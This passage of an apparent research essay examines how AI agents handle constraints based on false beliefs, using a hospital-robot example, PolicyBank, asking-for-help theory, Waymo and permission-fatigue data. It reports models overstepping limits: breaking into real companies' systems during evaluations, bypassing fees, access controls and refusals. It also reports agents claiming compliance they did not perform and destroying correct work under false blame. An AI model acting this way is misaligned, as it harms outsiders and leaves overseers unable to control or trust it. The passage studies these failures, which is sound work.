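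In one example, a robot must cross a building to reach a goal. It must keep its camera on, and it must not enter room 5 while it senses a person. The only route goes through room 5, and the robot might sense a person the whole time, so it isn't guaranteed to reach the goal. An earlier method attributed the problem to the safety rules as a group, including the one about the camera.

The newer method removes one safety rule at a time and checks whether any controller could then guarantee the task. If the task is still impossible, the method discards the rule, because it isn't needed to explain the failure. Otherwise, the method puts the rule back. The rules left at the end form a minimal set: dropping any one of them would make the task possible. There may be several such sets, and the order of the checks determines which one the method finds.

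This method wouldn't catch the corridor ban unless an engineer added a deadline, because the ban makes trips slower but not impossible. Suppose the long route takes 12 minutes and the corridor takes 7. If the robot must deliver within 10 minutes, the method would identify the deadline and the ban together as the cause of the failure.

Dropping either rule would solve the problem, so the explanation doesn't show which one is mistaken. It also covers only the demands on the robot, so it would omit assumptions about the environment such as "the floor is wet at night." It would still reduce a long list of rules to two that someone can check.

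Meng and Kress-Gazit's factory robot, described earlier, reports to its user only when it can't repair its own plan. Reports of successful repairs would also help a designer who wants to correct the original assumptions.

### PolicyBank

A developer can also look for faulty rules before deploying an agent. PolicyBank (Choi et al., April 2026) is a system for doing this with customer service agents. A trusted developer tests the agent and points out its mistakes, and the system identifies which written rule the agent should reinterpret.

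They sort the gaps between the specified (written) rules and the required ones, mentioned earlier, into three kinds.

| Kind of gap | Specified rule | Required rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Travel insurance gives a full refund if a customer cancels for health or weather reasons | Insurance also covers other reasons, such as losing a job |
| Missing exception | A customer may exchange an item only for a different version of the same product | A customer may exchange a broken item for an identical one |
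| False dependency | A customer with a delayed flight can get compensation if they want to change or cancel | Compensation does not depend on wanting to change or cancel |

The gaps come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers talk to a service agent. Choi and colleagues used its 50 airline and 114 retail tasks and found ten where the answer key contradicted the written rules. For each, they added three variants: a simpler one, one with a different customer or product, and a harder one. This gave 21 new airline tasks and 9 new retail tasks. Each set of variants came straight after its original, to test whether the agent had learned from one correction.

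After every task, the system receives a pass or fail grade and a short explanation of what the agent should have done. A second model reads the conversation and this feedback, judges whether the agent or the rule was at fault, and may add or revise a memory entry. Each entry covers one use of one tool, such as cancelling an insured flight, and lists the conditions for it. The agent looks up these entries in later conversations.

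The comparison included three other memory systems, all of which treat the written rules as fixed. Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory learn from successful attempts, while ReasoningBank also learns from failures. The figures are the agent's success rates on the new tasks.

| Memory | Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | Retail, Gemini 3 Pro | Retail, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
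| None | 1% | 30% | 31% | 47% |
| Synapse | 2% | 33% | 36% | 27% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 1% | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| ReasoningBank | 23% | 45% | 64% | 45% |
| PolicyBank | 74% | 72% | 83% | 78% |

Only Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory, using Gemini on the airline tasks, had near-zero success, though Choi and colleagues describe existing memory systems in general that way. Gemini solved 90% of the same tasks when people gave it the corrected rules, a setup the paper calls the human oracle. PolicyBank's rise from 1% to 74% closes 82% of the gap between 1% and the oracle's 90%.

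The result is weaker when the agent has to succeed consistently. PolicyBank solved a task four times out of four in 48% of cases, against 87% with the corrected rules, so it closed only 55% of the performance gap. When the agent received only a pass or fail, with no explanation, it solved 31% of the new tasks and almost none of them four times out of four. The developer's explanations therefore accounted for much of the improvement. The instructions for the second model also described faults very similar to those in the test, including an insurance rule that lists too few reasons, so the system might do worse on unfamiliar faults.

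The required rules may be wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* drops those tasks, including some whose answer keys contradict the written rules. Choi and colleagues instead treat the same kind of contradiction as evidence of what the airline wants.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, takes a third view, that some of the rules have more than one reasonable reading. The agents Cao tested usually withheld compensation from customers who didn't want to change or cancel, and failed 23 of 24 attempts at two such tasks. The airline is fictional, so no one can ask it which reading it meant. Cao considers the agents' reading defensible and recommends clarifying the rule itself.

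Unlike the corridor ban, most of these gaps don't come from a false belief. The compensation rule is just badly drafted. The insurance rule is probably badly worded too, unless its writer believed that people only need to cancel because of illness or weather. The exchange rule comes closest to a false belief, since it seems to assume that goods arrive intact, but that assumption is usually true and the rule needs an exception.

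In all these cases, the developer already knows the right answer. But in the hospital example, the feedback would come from a designer who thinks the floor is wet, so PolicyBank would learn that the robot was right to stay out.

Agents can also get the repair wrong, which is a reason to let people make it. After a correction about insurance, PolicyBank began to accept cancellations it should have refused, and it needed another correction to learn which ones to refuse. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tested agents on real software specifications and found that even when they correctly identified a fault, their revisions met only 47% of the criteria for fixing it. The agents were worst at noticing omissions, which include unstated assumptions.

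### What to put in the report

Software developers have long dealt with reports from people who notice a fault but can't fix it. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) ranks the steps to reproduce a problem as the most helpful part of a bug report, ahead of error traces, test cases and a description of what happened. It recommends a template, though it notes that this means more work for the reporter. Mistakes in the steps to reproduce are among the most serious problems for developers, according to the surveys reviewed in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026). For a suspect constraint, the equivalent of these steps is where and when someone should look to check it.

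Gomez's form covered the type of problem, an assessment of it, what the agent had tried and what a reviewer should do. A report on a constraint should also state the assumption that seems to be behind the constraint, so that a reader who knows better can correct it.

The report should contain evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's word. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of agents working under long written procedures, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request without opening the laboratory results it was supposed to check, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. *No Attack Required* found that agents with contradictory rules followed one and claimed to have followed both. A sensor log or a door record is therefore better evidence than the agent's summary.

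The hospital robot's report might look like this.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Stay out of the corridor at night. |
| Apparent assumption | The cleaners wash the floor every night, so it is wet. The rule gives no reason, so this is a guess. |
| Evidence against it | The moisture sensor by the door read "dry" at 1 a.m. on 3, 4 and 5 March (log attached). One sensor took all three readings, so a single fault could explain them. |
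| What the robot did meanwhile | It took the long route on all 120 trips, which added 600 minutes. It will stay out of the corridor until someone changes the rule. |
| What would settle the matter | Touch the floor at 1 a.m., or ask the cleaning manager when the cleaners wash it. If it is dry, ask the designer whether the ban has another purpose, such as letting patients sleep. |

The robot's report gives no single probability, because the figure is 97.5% if the readings are independent and 32% if they share a fault. A staff member can judge the sensor better than the robot can. In the last entry, the robot asks about the floor before asking about the ban, because a designer with the old cleaning schedule would just confirm that the ban is correct. For the same reason, the robot should send a copy to the cleaning manager.

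## When should an agent ask permission to test a constraint?

A report can wait in a queue for days while the robot keeps taking the long route. Instead of complying until then or entering without permission, the robot could ask the nurse on duty tonight to walk over and touch the floor, which might take her 2 minutes and settle the question until morning.

Let p again be the robot's probability that the floor is dry, and suppose that water is the only reason for the ban. With the same gain of 5 minutes a trip on a dry floor and loss of 55 on a wet one, the options are worth, over a night of 40 trips:

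- 0 for complying
- 200p − 2,200(1 − p) for entering without asking
- 200p − 2 for asking, because the robot then enters only if the nurse finds the floor dry

Asking beats complying if 200p > 2, which means p is above 1%. It beats entering without asking if 2,200(1 − p) > 2, which means p is below about 99.9%. The robot should therefore ask unless it is almost certain one way or the other.

If the ward is empty and a check takes an engineer 100 minutes at night, asking is the best choice over a smaller range of p. It beats complying only if p is above 50%, and beats entering only if p is below about 95%. The middle three rows of the table use the probabilities that the robot reached earlier after one, two and three independent "dry" readings.

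| Probability that the floor is dry | Complying | Entering without asking | Asking, at 2 minutes | Asking, at 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | −2,188 | −1 | −99 |
| 32% | 0 | −1,432 | 62 | −36 |
| 81% | 0 | −256 | 160 | 62 |
| 97.5% | 0 | 140 | 193 | 95 |
| 99.95% | 0 | 198.8 | 197.9 | 99.9 |

With the engineer, entering without asking looks best at 97.5%. But the table leaves out the other reasons to comply, such as the spare beds that may be in the corridor.

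### The value of information

The same comparison works for any choice under uncertainty. If U(a, s) is the value of action a when the environment is in state s, then learning s before choosing is worth

VOI = E[max over a of U(a, s)] − max over a of E[U(a, s)].

The value of information (VOI) is the average result of looking and then choosing, minus the best average result of choosing without looking. An agent should ask if the VOI exceeds the burden of asking.

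For the corridor, an answer is worth 200p minutes up to the 91.7% threshold and 2,200(1 − p) minutes above it. This value peaks at 183 minutes at the threshold, so the robot should never spend more than that to get an answer. At 50%, where the robot is least sure about the floor, an answer is worth only 100 minutes, because the robot would comply without it and is less likely than at the threshold to learn that it needn't.

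The wide range for a 2-minute check also depends on one answer covering 40 trips. If someone keeps spilling water and the nurse has to look before every trip, asking is worthwhile only between 40% and 96%. The nurse's time may also be worth more than the robot's. If one of her minutes counts as ten of the robot's, a single check counts as 20 robot minutes and the range is 10% to 99.1%.

Entering without asking would lose less time than the table suggests if the robot turned back after its first fall. It would then lose about 540 minutes on a wet night instead of 2,200. With a 100-minute check, asking would stop being the best option at about 82% instead of 95%. This strengthens the case for trying the corridor when a fall would only spill some supplies, but turning back afterward would not protect a patient whom the robot hit on its first fall.

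### How often an agent has to ask

An agent that works for years will keep meeting new situations, and nobody can answer a question about each one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how rarely an agent can ask for help without becoming dangerous.

In their model, an agent faces a series of T situations. In each one, it either acts on its own or queries a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability that action yₜ in situation xₜ does not cause a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The agent never observes this probability. Its chance of getting through the whole series is the product of its payoffs, and its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the mentor:

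R_T = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ),

where π is the mentor's policy. The agent can reuse advice because the model assumes "local generalization": what the mentor did in situation x′ is nearly as safe in a similar situation x. The loss in safety is at most L times the distance between them.

Their first theorem shows that if the agent's rate of queries falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where the right action in one gives no clue to the right action in another. An agent that seldom asks never gets advice about most sections and has to guess. Local generalization limits the danger of each wrong guess, but the risks add up. For example, 500 wrong guesses with a 1% risk each leave a 0.7% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

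The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner. Another is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of answers. The class of rules "enter if the moisture reading is below m," with one rule for each number m, has a VC dimension of 1. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, an agent can make its regret and its rate of queries both go to zero as T grows. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated in a few places.

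Their algorithm assigns weights to candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. It usually follows a high-weight policy. It asks the mentor at random moments, which keeps the number of mistakes low. It also asks when it is about to take an action that the mentor has not been recorded taking in a similar enough situation, which limits the danger of each mistake.

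The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the rate of queries shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)). Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps when n = 1 and about 4 trillion times as many when n = 10. This is a worst-case bound, so a real agent might make far fewer queries, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The 2024 model also judges the agent only on avoiding catastrophe, and compares it with the mentor on the same series of situations. In a hospital, one mistake can change later situations, since a robot that breaks a wheel at 1 a.m. makes no deliveries at 2 a.m. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the theory to such cases. It gives the example of a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other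 to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying cannot know which to choose before acting, but a mentor can tell it.

Their proof has three steps:

1. Take a learner that receives feedback at every step and turn it into one that receives feedback only when it asks.
2. Make it ask in unfamiliar situations, so that it avoids catastrophe.
3. Prove that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every environment the model allows also earns high reward.

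The agent's average reward per step then approaches the mentor's while its query rate falls to zero, even though nobody resets the agent to its starting point.

Both papers rely on the agent noticing when a situation is unfamiliar. If the cleaners switched to a slippery polish that looks the same to the robot's sensors, the robot would treat the floor as familiar and would not ask permission.

### A mentor with the same false belief

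Both papers measure the agent's regret against the mentor's performance, and the mentor can be wrong. Suppose the hospital's mentor believes the old cleaning schedule still applies and always takes the long route at night. A robot that copies the mentor perfectly has no regret but still loses 200 minutes every night.

At noon, when the floor is wet, the same mentor would send the robot down the corridor until it fell. The 2024 theorem then guarantees almost nothing, because a mentor who is sure to cause a catastrophe is easy to match. Plaut and colleagues recognise this and argue that high-stakes uses of AI need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use AI where no such mentor exists.

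An agent can sometimes do better than its mentor. The 2025 paper describes a 2019 result by Kosoy, in which the agent's reward eventually approaches the best possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The result requires a finite number of states and possible environments. In the hospital, the robot could learn about the dry corridor from a mentor who occasionally used it, but not from one who always obeyed the ban.

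The robot should therefore ask for a measurement instead of an opinion. The night manager's opinion has a value of information of zero because she relies on the old schedule, but she can agree to let someone touch the floor without changing her mind. People who disagree about a constraint can often still agree to test it. Even if she thinks there is only a 5% chance that the floor is dry, by her own estimate a check would save 10 minutes on average and take 2.

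### Designing the test

Looking at the floor doesn't always settle whether the ban is needed. Suppose the nurse finds the floor dry, but the cleaners have started using a new polish and nobody knows whether the robot's wheels grip it. Someone has to drive the robot over the polish to find out, and the robot needs permission because this means suspending the ban.

An engineer should first simulate the trip with many different values for the grip. The simulation can show what would happen with the worst plausible grip and how soon the robot would detect that it was slipping. If the robot would hit a wall with that grip even at its slowest speed, the hospital shouldn't run the test in that form. The simulation can't reveal the real grip, because the engineer has to supply the value.

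The first real step should be small and easy to undo, such as driving 1 metre into the corridor at a crawl, with no load, and backing out. If that goes well, the robot can go further or faster, much as SafeOpt widens its set of safe settings. Whether a step is reversible depends on what the robot is carrying. Staff can pick up an empty robot that has tipped over, but they may not be able to replace a spilled blood sample. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with AI coding agents, similarly suggests that agents provide checkpoints and a way to roll back their actions, so that people don't have to catch every problem before they approve an action.

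The robot also needs a fallback controller, a simpler program that takes over when something goes wrong. The fallback must work even if the belief under test is false. Hard braking might not, because it relies on grip, which is in doubt during the test. A crawl slow enough for a nurse to hold the robot back by a strap would be safer, because it works on either kind of floor.

The engineer should decide in advance when the test ends and what counts as success. Suppose a slippery floor would cause a fall on 10% of trips. The chance of 29 trips without a fall would be 4.7%, so the hospital might agree to lift the ban after 29 clean trips and to stop at the first fall. If the robot could start counting again after each fall, its chance of passing on a slippery floor would rise to 21% within five attempts, and with unlimited attempts it would be sure to pass eventually.

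Measuring a harmless warning sign is better than waiting for a fall. If the wheels would slip measurably on half of all trips over a slippery floor, five trips without a slip would be about as convincing as 33 without a fall as evidence that the floor isn't slippery. The engineer would first have to check that the wheel sensors detect slipping, perhaps on a wet patch in a closed room.

Finally, the people who bear the risk should agree to it. The night manager can accept the risk of damage to the hospital's robot, but not the risk that the robot will knock over a patient. A sleeping patient can't consent. The easiest solution is to keep people away from the robot by closing the corridor for ten minutes and posting someone at each end.

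Permission for a test should cover only that test. The manager might allow five unloaded trips before 4 a.m., after which the ban applies again. If the manager says no, the robot shouldn't look for another way to run the test. Coding agents sometimes work around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, one interviewee refused several requests and then watched the agent continue by another approach. The interviewee could no longer tell whether the agent still respected the boundary they had tried to set.

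### Too many questions at once

All these calculations assume that someone will answer promptly. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask for confirmation before it crosses.

Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But the power cut also caused a spike in requests for confirmation, which created a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. Some cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo paused the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

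Waymo says it introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and that they worked well in smaller outages. The checks amounted to a constraint based on the assumption that few cars would need an answer at the same time. That was reasonable for a small fleet, but Waymo kept the rule unchanged as the fleet grew.

Requests for permission can quickly overwhelm the people who answer them. Suppose a company's staff can answer 40 requests a minute from its self-driving cars and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. The waiting cars block the streets, even though each had a good reason to ask.

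Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that poor handling of the queue might have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would explain. He noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free certain cars first. He added that if the power cut had taken down wireless communications, the cars could not have received any help.

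An agent therefore needs a safe way to behave when it gets no answer. The hospital robot can take the long route, but a car at a junction has no equally good option.

Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars' questions had a common cause, so many of them could be answered with the same information, much as the nurse's single check covered 40 trips.

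An agent that asks too little can also cause harm. In November 2026, Waymo filed a recall concerning junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision involving a robotaxi that had followed an officer's directions before the officer was temporarily obstructed. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that robotaxis had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and that the recall appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before filing the recall.

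Neither article connects this recall with the changes Waymo made after the power cut, and the collision may have been unrelated to them. But the two problems can arise at the same junction, since police also directed traffic by hand during the power cut. A car there may block an ambulance if it waits for confirmation, or hit someone if it moves off when it loses sight of the officer.

### What an automatic "yes" is worth

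People who answer a permission request quickly may not have thought about it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't mean that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published these figures to support replacing manual approval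 with an automated check. But even if people refused three times as often when working on their own code, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Suppose that 1% of an agent's requests are dangerous, and that a person approves 97% of all requests but refuses 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Then 0.89% of the approved requests are still dangerous. If the person refuses only 5% of the dangerous ones, the figure is 0.98%. In both cases, approval gives the agent almost no evidence that a request is safe.

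Suppose the hospital robot is 90% sure that the corridor floor is dry, and a tired nurse approves every trip over a dry floor and 86.4% of trips over a wet one. Her approval raises the robot's confidence only to 91.2%, below the 91.7% threshold for using the corridor. If the robot nevertheless relied on her approval for the whole night, it would lose an average of 12 minutes compared with complying with the constraint, including the 2 minutes spent asking.

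Frequent requests can also lead people to stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a request that was too uninformative to judge (a few cases involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

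Asking less often should help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that asks a person about five actions with one that asks about hundreds. The second nominally provides more oversight, but by the three-hundredth request the reviewer is likely to approve a malicious action out of habit. The paper therefore treats human attention as a limited resource. Anthropic's figures support this, but they also suggest that asking less often won't be enough, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

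The kind of question may matter more. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they notice more dangers in them, because some probably just want a different design. A robot should therefore ask once for approval of a whole constraint test, including its worst plausible outcome, instead of asking before every metre. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes, as a hypothesis for future research, that previews of an action's effects lead people to review requests more closely and make better decisions.

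People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works for long coding tasks, which a person can stop partway through, but it wouldn't help with a single irreversible action.

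In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to just 89.6%. But an automated check is also a constraint that can be mistaken. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A person then looks at the cases where the check may be wrong, although by then the agent may already have tried several ways around it.

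## What do AI agents do today when their instructions rest on a false belief?

A hospital could program its robot to obey a ban that seems mistaken, report it and ask someone to check it. A company that trains a language model has less direct control, so it writes rules for the behaviour it wants and trains the model to follow them.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it revises periodically. Microsoft released a 37-page draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company wants the code to guide model development from 2027.

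Anthropic wants Claude to treat the business that deploys it much as a new employee treats a manager. Claude should usually follow a strange or restrictive instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even if the business doesn't state it. In an example from Claude's constitution, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather. A new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give it.

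The corridor ban would easily pass this test, because a wet floor is a plausible reason to close a corridor and the test doesn't require anyone to check whether the floor is still wet.

OpenAI ranks its own rules above those of developers who build on its models, and developers' rules above those of users. It also wants a model to consider both the wording of an instruction and the intention behind it. This helps when a rule is badly drafted, like most of those that PolicyBank corrects, but it doesn't help in the hospital example, because the designer intended to close the corridor.

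Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct leaves a model the least room to act on its own opinion of a rule. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

A model that follows a doubtful rule can still object to it. Anthropic lets Claude raise concerns in the conversation, propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. Claude may also use a reporting channel if someone with the authority to do so has set one up. It may not lie, sabotage the work or secretly hold back effort. Anthropic prefers that Claude object before a task starts, because a half-finished job can do more harm than finishing it or never starting. OpenAI wants a model to point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, and then to respect the user's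 decision.

The three companies also want a model to accept failure when it can't finish a task within the rules. Microsoft's draft requires this outright. OpenAI limits an agent to an agreed scope of goals and side effects, so an agent that can't finish within that scope has to stop or ask. Anthropic tells Claude that when it meets an obstacle, such as a failed test or a denied permission, it should be especially careful before concluding that the situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply. Claude should also consider what its action would do if the situation were real. Anthropic would much rather have Claude report that it can't do the task than break the rules.

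Their reasons differ. Anthropic says that Claude often lacks context, can't check what people tell it, may be the target of deception, and runs as many copies that could all make the same mistake. It adds that imperfect training may have given Claude mistaken values without Claude knowing. OpenAI wants to guard against models pursuing the wrong goal, including through misunderstanding, and against errors in carrying out the right one. Microsoft is concerned with future systems that surpass people at most tasks. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes the company as calling control of such systems "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced."

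These reasons could lead the companies in different directions. Part of Anthropic's argument for deference would weaken if Claude could see more of its surroundings and check more claims, while Microsoft's argument gets stronger as models become more capable.

### The false statement about internet access

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In each exercise, the model was given a fictional scenario and had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the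 exercises.

The instructions didn't limit where the model could search. Such a limit would have seemed pointless to anyone who believed the network was sealed, so the false belief made the constraints too lax. As with the missing noon ban in the hospital, the absence of a rule was not evidence of safety.

The models drew different conclusions once they met signs that their targets were real.

| Model | Runs | What it concluded | Did it stop? |
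|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The company was real but belonged to the exercise | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The internet it had reached was a simulation | No |
| Internal research model | 1 | It had reached a replica of the internet; later, that its target was real | Yes, after the second conclusion |

Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real and unacceptable attack if the internet were real. It then dismissed the concern because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign that someone had staged the scene. It never returned to the question. The robot with a prior of zero made a similar mistake when it decided that a working sensor was broken.

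In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mostly on the faulty setup and thought the models had been misled and that their mistake was arguably reasonable. In September, it withdrew part of that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for being willing to risk harm to finish a task.

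The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the run. When the researchers restarted the run from various points with clearer signs that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In its original reasoning, it had noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

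The false statement doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did, because changing the model's belief mostly didn't change its behaviour. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

The one model that stopped may have done so by chance, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after it couldn't abort its task. Written rules that tell an agent to accept failure are of little use if its software gives it no way to abort the task.

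Claude had good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose that only one such exercise in 10,000 has a real internet connection by mistake, and that breaking into a real company does 100,000 times as much harm as finishing the exercise does good. A model that always concludes "simulation" is then right 99.99% of the time, which is below the 99.999% threshold given by L / (G + L) from the corridor example. The model should therefore stop before it attacks any machine outside its assignment, even if it has seen nothing suspicious.

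Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if the instructions had listed which systems were in and out of scope. Such a list would have taken a sentence or two to write, and it protects outsiders whether or not the network is sealed, which makes it a better constraint than one that works only when it is.

### Working around restrictions

Models also go past limits for reasons other than a false statement about the environment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, reached data behind a fee or an access control, and got around the limits of its own tool for reading web pages. It also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server.

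In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it could have stopped, which had been contrary to the constitution since January. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

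These cases show that an obstacle can be enough to make a model look for another route. They don't show how often this happens, because Anthropic describes the runs in which something went wrong and doesn't say in how many runs Claude met a restriction and stopped. They also don't show how well Claude distinguishes mistaken constraints from correct ones, because a fee or a tool limit need not rest on a false belief.

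### Giving in to a false accusation

More deference would have helped in the October cases, but an agent can also do harm by deferring to someone who is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when someone falsely blames their finished work for a later problem.

The study used 365 tasks. In some, the agent inherited correct work along with saved evidence for it. In others, it first did the work itself and verified it. The agent was then told that the work was wrong, but not what to do about it. Its files contained reasons to keep the work, but the facts needed to settle the matter were in an outside system it couldn't reach. The right response was therefore to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

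In one task, a senior colleague blamed a website's security certificate for a fault and asked the agent to fix it. The certificate was correct, and no replacement existed. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that the site needed the certificate but removed it, which disabled the site's encrypted connections. Three other models with the same evidence kept the certificate and asked the provider to check.

The researchers measured damage by replaying later events, such as attempts to connect to the site, and counting failures. They ran 14 models in Claude Code, including these seven.

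| Model | Accepted the blame, at least in part | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.7% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

Opus 5 damaged the work more than twice as often as it accepted the blame. In 59% of the runs where it did damage, it had already found and cited the evidence for leaving the work alone. The weakest models mostly believed the accusation and acted on it. A reviewer who read only what Opus 5 wrote about the accusation would underestimate how often it damaged the work.

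Two of the researchers' remedies resemble constraints. One is a written rule that forbids the agent to delete or reverse verified work unless it has new evidence it can check in its own files. The other is a gate in the surrounding software that blocks such actions until the agent cites that kind of evidence or the user confirms a second time. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, each running in four programs, the rule reduced the rate of damage from 41.9% to 13.2%, and the gate reduced it to 11.9%. A version of the gate that switches on only when the agent already seems to be giving in reduced it to 10.8%.

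All the accusations in these tests were false, so an agent that ignored every complaint would have scored perfectly. Most complaints at work are presumably justified. If 90 out of 100 were, then at the measured rates the written rule would save about 3 pieces of correct work among the 10 false complaints, but it might delay the repair of up to 90 real faults if the proof of them lay outside the agent's files. The rule could still be worthwhile where a deletion is permanent and a delay lasts ten minutes. Mao and colleagues note that others could extend their design to justified accusations, which would show how much the remedies hinder justified repairs.

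The rule also doesn't help an agent that is mistaken. It protects work because someone has verified it, and the hospital's designer had presumably once verified that the corridor was wet.

### Requests that can't all be met

Many everyday requests rest on a false belief. Someone might ask for a seaside hotel in August for under £50 when none exists. An agent could explain the problem and suggest somewhere further inland, or it could recommend an £80 hotel without mentioning that it exceeds the budget. Users notice immediately when an agent refuses unnecessarily, but they may not notice that it has changed their request until they get the bill.

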